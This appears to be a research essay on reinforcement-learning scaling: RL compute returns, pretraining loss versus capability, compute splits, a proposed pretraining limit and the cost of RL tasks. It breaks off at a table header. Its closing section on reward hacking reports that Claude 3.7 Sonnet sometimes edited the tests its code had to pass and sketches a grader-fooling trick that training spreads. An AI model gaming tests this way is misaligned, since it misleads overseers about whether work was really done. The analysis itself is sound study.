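Longer reasoning may also explain part of the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts. In the forum discussion, Ord pointed to DeepSeek's training chart, in which the average rollout grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 steps. If rollouts grow in proportion to the number of steps so far, ten times as many steps take about 100 times as much compute. A model that improves with each tenfold increase in steps would then gain only half as much from each tenfold increase in compute. A grade still carries at most one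 bit however long the rollout is, so the compute needed per bit keeps rising, a step the information argument was missing.

The reader who had raised the problem agreed with this calculation but still doubted that RL scaled as poorly as Ord thought. Under Ord's theory, RL compute needs three times as many tenfold increases as pretraining compute to produce the same improvement. The reader guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, in which case matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more.

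Some of RL's poor returns may have come from overusing the same tasks, because while RL compute was cheap, developers could add compute more easily than good tasks. They can fix that by spending more on tasks, and experiments by He and colleagues suggest that new tasks and environments help more than extra rollouts. Developers can also limit the length of rollouts, but this is less attractive because much of RL's benefit comes from teaching the model to use long ones.

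### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often uses compute more efficiently than extra RL. It adds that Ord may have underestimated the value of inference, because a model can also make several attempts and choose the best.

It disputes how much can be read from OpenAI's charts. They have few data points, the main ones had no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know which details of the training affected the slope. The missing numbers matter less now that OpenAI's later version has confirmed the hundredfold range, but the other two problems remain.

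Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope can change. In one published comparison, performance improved more than twice as fast with one RL recipe as with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. The experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's runs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have done the same. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of total compute, and Epoch AI thinks recipes and tasks have probably improved a lot since. Developers have also put much of their effort into new subjects, and any gains there wouldn't appear in a chart of AIME scores.

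Another argument in the reply is that the inference burden shrinks over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two.

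At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of a request would disappear in about a year and a half to two years. This suggests that expensive capabilities won't stay expensive, but it doesn't show that RL has better returns, because customers who want the newest capabilities still have to pay the higher price. Epoch AI also warns that the fall in price may be exaggerated, because smaller models trained on the output of larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in general use.

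Both sides accept that more inference can't substitute for RL on some abilities. According to Epoch AI, RL lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference. Many of these tasks take many steps, so the new model still uses a lot of tokens, but the old model couldn't have done them with the same number. Ord's ratio therefore applies best to problems that the earlier model could sometimes solve, and it is a poor measure of RL's value for the rest.

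### Equal loss, unequal scores

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that RL and other post-training had produced large gains. Jared Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The public index combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. These are the figures as reported by 机器之心:

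| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within one company. Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that each developer measured loss on its own data and in its own units. The scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

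The three Claude models had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose by more than 10 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's public index, which Anthropic doesn't control, gives similar results. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and o3 scored 147.1, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

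Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. That seems right, but the data don't support a stronger claim, because post-training also includes fine-tuning on worked examples and o3 writes far more reasoning than GPT-4o. The same caution applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose advantage over its predecessor mostly disappeared when Ord compared them at the same number of tokens. Its 7.6-point lead on Anthropic's index comes mainly from RL and longer reasoning together.

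There are also some doubts about the loss figures. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company admitted the sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That could distort comparisons with GPT-4 and earlier models, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

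The table can't show how much capability each unit of RL compute adds, because OpenAI hasn't published the RL compute for any of these models. A 22-point gain would be much more impressive if RL had used 1% as much compute as pretraining than if it had used ten times as much. GPT-4.5's 10-point lead over GPT-4o came with more pretraining, but nobody can compare the returns without knowing how much more.

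OpenAI disclosed that o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. If that refers to RL compute, the tenfold increase accompanied a rise of 6.5 points on Anthropic's index, or 4.4 on the public one. This is only a rough estimate of the return on RL compute, because it assumes that nothing else improved between the two models.

### Faster progress since 2024

AI progress sped up as developers moved towards RL, though one might have expected it to slow if RL had such poor returns. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines fitted the data better than one, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards.

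The acceleration could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and it could have begun at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Taken literally, those dates mean it began before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. But the method requires the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could make the acceleration appear to start earlier than it did.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did find such a jump. It compared several possible trends on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the data can also be explained without a single break.

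It is hard to attribute all of this to RL, because developers increased RL, had models write out their reasoning and gave them more inference compute, all within a few months. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning models and other models is therefore not perfectly clean. The three measures also lean heavily towards maths and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their RL.

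The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. The result may mean that the benefits of RL are narrower than the other measures suggest, but the data covers only about a year before reasoning models, which is too short to detect a modest change.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL may have caused both changes, reaching Anthropic later. If so, the staggered timing would strengthen the case for RL, because a change in how the index works should have affected both companies at once.

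However, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The company's later acceleration could reflect a larger RL stage or the use of AI agents in its own research. Data on Anthropic's RL compute would help settle this, but none are public. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, so recent gains can't all be due to RL.

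The period before that is more informative. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3, a gain of more than 24 points in about a year and a half. Better text prediction can't explain most of that gain.

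### Returns per tenfold increase

People who say RL returns fall off quickly may mean that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds little, that RL is poor value at current budgets, or that scores will soon stop rising. The evidence for each claim is different, and any one could be true without the others.

Ord is probably right that, in the period he studied, a tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Two training curves and the comparison between o1 and o3 all suggest this, at least for competition maths. It is much less certain that RL also does worse than pretraining. This seems more likely than not, since longer rollouts make each step take more compute, but the estimate that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases to achieve the same improvement is little more than a guess.

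Progress since o3 also shows that the early slope is a poor guide to what developers can achieve. The best public ECI score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, producing that gain through RL alone would have taken about 3,000 times as much as o3 used. If o3's RL stage had cost just $5 million, that would have cost $15 billion. Developers must have achieved much of the improvement in other ways, through better recipes and tasks, more inference or stronger pretrained models.

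### Returns per dollar

A training stage with poor returns per tenfold increase in compute can still give high returns per dollar if spending on it starts small. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on RL. A tenfold increase in RL costs another $9 million, while a tenfold increase in pretraining costs another $900 million. If the extra pretraining improves the model three times as much, as Ord's estimate implies, but costs 100 times as much, then RL gives about 33 times the improvement per dollar.

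At parity, this advantage is gone. If the developer already spends $100 million on each stage, a tenfold increase costs $900 million either way, and pretraining gives three times the improvement. Somewhere in between, an extra dollar is equally useful in both stages. A simple formula shows where:

capability = constant + a × log₁₀(pretraining spending) + b × log₁₀(RL spending)

Let a be the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining and b the gain from a tenfold increase in RL. An extra dollar is better spent on RL as long as the ratio of RL spending to pretraining spending is below b/a. On Ord's estimate, b/a is one third, so a developer should favour RL until it costs a third as much as pretraining. If a tenfold increase in RL is half as good as one in pretraining, the threshold is 50%, and if the two are equally good, it is 100%. The formula assumes that the stages work independently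 and that there is enough good text to make more pretraining worthwhile, neither of which is guaranteed.

So when RL cost a few percent as much as pretraining, extra money was almost certainly better spent on RL, even on Ord's pessimistic figures. Ord largely agrees, and estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000 (he rounds this to a million), which nobody could afford. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL before the cheap gains ran out.

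For developers that spend about as much on RL as on pretraining, it is uncertain whether RL returns fall off faster. If xAI really spent that much on RL for Grok 4, it either went well past the point at which Ord's figures would justify more RL or got better returns than he estimated. It might also have wanted skills that are hard to learn from text, such as working with tools for hours at a time. The ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year through mid-2026, so the slowdown Ord expected hadn't appeared. But pretraining had also started to improve again, which could have hidden weaker returns to RL.

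### Distance to a ceiling

Ord assumes that the roughly straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-curve, but the charts don't show where the curve will flatten, so we can't use them to judge how close RL is to a ceiling.

The plateaus in controlled experiments also don't carry over to leading developers, which keep changing their models, recipes and tasks. The ECI is a better guide to their progress because it can keep rising as harder benchmarks are added, and it hadn't levelled off by mid-2026. An imminent ceiling on overall capability is therefore unlikely, but there may still be ceilings on particular RL runs. A developer may already have hit such a ceiling and got past it by adding tasks or starting from a better pretrained model.

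## How pretraining and RL depend on each other

RL starts from a pretrained model, so pretraining and RL don't work independently, although the formula for dividing a budget between them assumed they do. A better pretrained model may learn more from the same RL compute, or it may have less left to learn. The balance between these effects matters for how much a developer should spend on each stage, and for whether more RL can make up for stalled progress in pretraining.

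### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the return to the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. Suppose a model scores 20% on some test. Doubling its pretraining compute would raise the score to 30%, and so would doubling its RL compute. The relationship between the stages shows only when the developer doubles both:

| | Neither doubled | Only RL doubled | Only pretraining doubled | Both doubled |
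|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Independent | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Substitutes | 20% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

If doubling RL compute adds 10 points to the weaker pretrained model, it might add 20 to the stronger one when pretraining and RL are complements, but only 3 when they are substitutes.

In every row, a developer that can't expand pretraining can still reach 30% by doubling RL. Developers may therefore be able to use more of one stage in place of the other even if the stages are complements. The last column is the one that matters for compute demand. If the stages are complements, a developer that uses cheaper compute to pretrain a better model then has more reason to buy RL compute too.

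### Both stages in miniature

Properly measuring how pretraining and RL depend on each other requires pretraining many models and running RL on each of them several times, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses small models that play chess instead. Each move takes four tokens (the piece, its starting square, destination and a marker for events such as check), and the vocabulary has 81 tokens.

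The team pretrained the models to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a chess website. It then fine-tuned them on puzzles with worked reasoning, written as possible continuations of the game instead of words. Finally, it ran RL on about 62,000 puzzles, with 8 rollouts per puzzle. The reward was 1 if a rollout got every move of the solution right and 0 otherwise.

There were ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and 11 pretraining budgets, from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, the team ran RL from several points in pretraining, making 36 combinations. It fitted this law to the results:

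pass rate = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

- L is the pretraining loss.
- C is the RL compute in FLOP.
- f(L) is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL.
- g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

On puzzles of medium difficulty, the fitted values give:

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

A model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 has a pass rate of about 14% after RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 has a pass rate of about 24%. Before RL, their pass rates are about 6% and 10%, according to a separate and rougher fit. RL therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the weaker model's pass rate and 14 to the stronger one's, so pretraining and RL are complements by this measure. They are not complements in proportional terms, because RL multiplies the pass rate by about 2.3 in both cases. The gain in percentage points is the better guide for a developer whose customers pay for solved problems.

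Pretraining also affected how fast RL improved the model. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and making the model ten times as large raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. These ranges come from refitting the law with one model size left out each time. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show where their scores would level off. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

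The pattern did not hold on easy puzzles. The larger and better-pretrained models soon solved nearly all of them, so extra RL could improve their results only slightly. Pretraining and RL can therefore look like substitutes on an easy test even when they look like complements on a hard one.

The results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For all but the smallest models, RL barely changed, and sometimes lowered, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, while more pretraining raised that chance. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted a correct move that had started below 5% probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. Where a program can check many attempts and keep the best, extra pretraining may help more than extra RL.

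### The best split of a fixed budget

With a fixed compute budget, any compute used for RL is unavailable for pretraining. Among the team's measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of total compute in the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

It then used the law to predict results for runs it hadn't carried out. The predictions covered 13 model sizes and 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 400 ways of splitting each budget. RL's share of total compute was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The table also converts these shares to RL compute divided by pretraining compute, ignoring the small amount used for fine-tuning.

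| | RL as a fraction of total FLOP | RL share, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-million-parameter model, measured runs | 5% to 32% | 5% to 47% |
| Best model size at each budget, fitted law | 20% to 28% | 25% to 39% |

The best RL share seems to rise with the budget in this setting. The rise appears in the measured runs even without the law, and changing the law's reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP moves the shares by only a few points. The exact optimum is uncertain because many splits come within half a percentage point of the best pass rate, but the whole range of good splits shifts towards a higher RL share as the budget grows.

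The rise from 5% to 47% overstates the trend, though. A 20-million-parameter model eventually learns most of what it can from more games, which leaves RL as the only good use for extra compute, but a developer with a bigger budget would train a bigger model. The rise from 25% to 39% allows for this and is fairly slow. It took roughly a sixtyfold increase in the budget, judging by how quickly the best model size grew with compute in the pretraining runs. Some of this rise may also come from the formula, in which pretraining loss approaches a floor but RL gains never flatten.

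### From chess to frontier models

If RL's share of total compute kept rising at the same rate up to 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100,000 times the largest budget in the simulation, it would reach roughly half. This matches the parity that xAI's chart showed for Grok 4, but the match is very weak evidence for the trend because the extrapolation is so long.

The law was already less accurate in much smaller extrapolations. The largest model, with 680 million parameters, was only about three times the size of the next largest. When the team left out all its results and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points for each of the other three sizes.

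In chess, doubling the number of pretraining tokens also removes a larger share of the loss that more data can remove, about 38% compared with about 18% in a well-known fit for language. The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depends on how quickly the returns to pretraining diminish, so it could be quite different for a language model. Every game in the pretraining data also helps with chess puzzles, whereas much of a general model's pretraining data has little to do with any particular RL task.

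The team also measured compute in FLOP. A FLOP of RL usually takes more chip time than a FLOP of pretraining, so a developer minimising cost would use less RL than these shares suggest.

There is some evidence that better pretraining also makes RL more productive in language models. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL from 14 checkpoints saved along the way. Models with more pretraining again reached higher scores after RL and improved faster during it. The team didn't look for the best split between pretraining and RL.

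### Starting RL before pretraining ends

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, tested whether RL works before pretraining is finished. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from maths data, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in three ways: with RL alone, by fine-tuning on worked solutions, and by fine-tuning followed by RL.

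RL began to help after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the roughly 20 billion that a common rule of thumb gives for a model of this size. At that point, RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%.

However, the 18% comes from the best of four runs. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved greatly and others not at all, depending on the random numbers used in training. In one comparison at 4 billion tokens, two runs had almost identical training scores, but only one improved on new problems, so a developer watching the training scores wouldn't have noticed the other's failure.

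RL became reliable at about 10 billion tokens. On GSM8K, RL alone beat fine-tuning and matched the two combined, although the model never saw a worked solution during RL. On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone improved every copy's accuracy but never matched fine-tuning.

More rollouts didn't make up for a weak starting point. To imitate an early model, Bansal and colleagues selected questions that their base model answered correctly in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Training with 64 rollouts per question reached about the same final accuracy as training with 5 but used far more compute per step.

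Pretraining has to come first, but it doesn't have to be complete before RL works. This makes it possible to alternate between the two. Bansal and colleagues didn't return to pretraining after RL, so they can't say whether alternating would work better than the usual order. The chess results suggest that starting RL early is often a poor use of compute. RL did improve weakly pretrained chess models, but when compute was limited, more pretraining improved them more.

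### OpenAI's loss curve

None of these experiments can show whether leading developers were running out of useful pretraining, though in 2025 there were reasons to think they were. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* observed that pretraining seemed to bring weaker returns than before, and suggested that RL gains might shrink if developers kept applying RL to pretrained models of the same quality.

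In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

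The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

Loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the typical probability of the correct token started at 40%, it would rise to 41% in a year at the old rate and to 47% at the new one.

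The new rate is based on less than ten months of data. METR later gave a range of about 4 to 10 times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed a problem with pretraining. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and a large amount of unused compute within a few months. gw criticises METR for omitting this explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is, the rapid fall should slow once the backlog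 is gone.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. It could happen in at least two ways. The test consists entirely of code, so putting more code into the pretraining data would lower the loss without improving the model as much at everything else. The tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have hidden some progress, because longer tokens are harder to predict. That would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

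Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, makes it less likely that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is purely an artefact. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. This fits gw's account, since it suggests that the long stall was mainly OpenAI's problem and not a limit every developer had reached.

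### Better pretraining without a jump in capabilities

If lower loss makes a model more capable and RL more productive, capabilities should have started to rise faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on December 5. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss barely changes. Both indexes let models use tokens flexibly, so models that use them well score higher. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, leaving the overall pace about the same. METR presented this only as a possible explanation, in a research note, which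 receives less review than its reports.

It is plausible, because OpenAI's reasoning models gained so much capability at almost constant loss. But it also means the better pretrained models did not produce an obvious extra gain from RL. Either the complementarity was modest, or OpenAI was getting less from RL by then for some other reason. Knowing how much RL compute OpenAI used for these models would help distinguish these explanations, but the company hasn't published the figure.

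OpenAI's loss was almost flat in the years before 2026, and RL accounted for much of the company's progress in that time. The later fall in loss suggests there was still plenty to gain from pretraining, so the view that RL replaced an exhausted pretraining stage now looks wrong, or at least much too strong. Raschka reads the curve as evidence that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring compared with RL, which fits 2026 better than the earlier years.

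The curve can't show how much of that gain came from compute, because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. If better algorithms produced most of the gain, pretraining could be progressing well without needing much more compute.

### What a limit on pretraining would do

Pachocki published the losses as part of a proposal to slow down AI development when necessary. Developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The debate that followed is useful evidence on whether RL can substitute for pretraining, because it was largely about how far developers could get with RL if they had to stop improving their pretrained models.

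Kaplan replied for Anthropic with three objections, summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss doesn't account for progress from RL, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And companies would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

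Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assessed the plan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They don't know how much further post-training can go without better pretrained models. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite the limit.

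They still support the proposal because they think it would slow progress and could grow into a broader standard. They would prefer one that also restrained research on pretraining algorithms, since developers could otherwise save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit ended. Letting post-training continue would somewhat reduce this buildup. They also point out that the measure is easy to game, since a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity.

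Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how far other improvements can substitute for lower pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that if the result applied to leading developers, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, but he is unsure that it does.

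"At most" may be too confident. Under a limit, developers would move staff and compute from pretraining to RL, which would make progress at fixed loss faster than Ivanov measured. However, developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models, some of which have better pretraining. A limit that covered the closed models would gradually cut off this help. If the stages are complements, RL would also gain less than it would have if pretrained models had kept improving.

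OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of such a limit, since its models improved rapidly while its pretraining loss barely changed. But OpenAI began that period with very little RL, so it could multiply its RL compute more cheaply than a developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

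## Tasks, graders and time as limits on RL compute

A developer that turns to RL because its pretraining has stalled needs chips, tasks that the model can solve some of the time, graders that the model can't fool, and enough time to run many updates one after another. If the tasks, graders or time run short, the developer may have no useful way to spend what it saves on cheaper compute.

### How a set of tasks wears out

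A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward. If it solves a task 99% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of 16 succeed with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Most of the other groups contain just one failure.

| Success rate | All 16 wrong | All 16 correct | Groups with a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
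| 90% | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 99% | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

As the model improves, its success rate on each task rises, and the task moves down the table. To get 100 mixed groups, a developer has to generate about 120 groups at a success rate of 90%, 670 at 99% and 6,300 at 99.9%. Each of these increases is more than fivefold, so halving the price of compute doesn't come close to offsetting either one.

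For an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups that build RL tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested including some tasks the model always fails, since they may become learnable later. The same person suggested dropping tasks once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so another interviewee wanted a person to solve it first.

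Finding suitable tasks also takes compute. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 64 rollouts have a 73% chance of including a success, and 128 have a 92% chance. Screening a hard task can therefore take as many rollouts as training on it once. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one RL stage of its Qwen model, but Patel and AJ point out that each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. They also note that a later stage covered more than 20 subjects with an undisclosed number of tasks.

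Other published task sets are also small. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained on 1,000 problems. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used 1,600 software tasks once each, with 8 rollouts per task, for a total of 12,800 rollouts and 100 updates. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 21 environments for long tasks, 15 for building software such as a chess engine and six for betting. A single environment, such as a copy of a website, may contain one task or hundreds. These sets are a poor guide to what leading developers have, since Anthropic alone has thousands of environments.

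### What new tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost $300,000. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, they would have cost several million dollars.

The compute spent on a task may cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it like this:

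500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

Mechanize assumed that developers would use each task in five runs, for a total of $2,400, and concluded that saving money on the task would be a false economy. The company sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The estimate could be much too high, because the $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, and a developer's own costs may be much lower. It could also be much too low, because it counts only one group of rollouts per task in each run, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues went through its problems about 18 times.

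If the figure of $2,400 of compute per task is accurate, $1 billion of RL compute would need about 420,000 tasks, which would cost between $83 million and $830 million at the interviewees' usual prices. If the price of compute halved, $1 billion of compute would need twice as many tasks. A developer that couldn't get them could run more rollouts on its existing tasks, but He and colleagues found that this gave the smallest returns.

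Cheaper compute also reduces the combined cost of tasks and compute by a smaller share when tasks are expensive. Suppose a task costs $1,000 and the compute used on it costs $2,400. Halving the price of compute reduces the combined cost by 35%. If the task costs $10,000, the combined cost falls by only about 10%.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That would still be well below $1 billion, but Wing's estimate covers only outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments.

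By July 2026 the figures were much larger. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reports that SemiAnalysis expected leading developers' data budgets, presumably combined, to exceed $10 billion that year, and that the best software tasks cost more than $10,000 each. Data budgets cover more than RL tasks, yet developers still spend more on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

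Leading developers can therefore afford more tasks, but Barber and Denain's interviewees said it is harder to maintain quality while producing more of them. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't using a language model to do it.

### Getting models to make the tasks

Developers can use compute to make tasks as well as to train models on them. For example, a program can remove a working feature from existing software. The model then has to restore the feature, and the software's own tests grade the result. Models can also write questions or build imitation websites for other models to work in.

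Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training on synthesised tasks in finance, law and consulting. The company raised an open model's average score on six benchmarks by 4.1 points. This is good evidence that synthesised tasks can improve a model, but it doesn't show how long the gains would continue as more tasks were added.

Erdil and colleagues expect automatically generated tasks to be less varied and to give weaker feedback than handmade ones. One person Barber and Denain interviewed complained that many website copies were buggy and useless because people had let AI write them without enough care. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but tasks from one generator may resemble each other. In the experiments by He and colleagues, adding tasks had almost no effect when there were too few environments.

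A task also needs a reliable grader. A model can write a question it can't answer, but the question is usable for training only if its answer is easy to check.

### When the model learns to fool the grader

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that its code was supposed to pass. A model may also look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code repository.

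A weak grader does more harm as training continues, because RL reinforces whatever earns reward. Suppose that in 1% of its rollouts, a model uses a trick that always passes the grader but never solves the task. In the other rollouts, it makes a real attempt and solves the task 30% of the time. The trick earns more reward on average than a real attempt, so training makes it more common. In this invented example, the odds of using the trick double every 50 updates, while the success rate of real attempts stays at 30%.

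| Updates | Rollouts using the trick | Measured pass rate | Tasks really solved |
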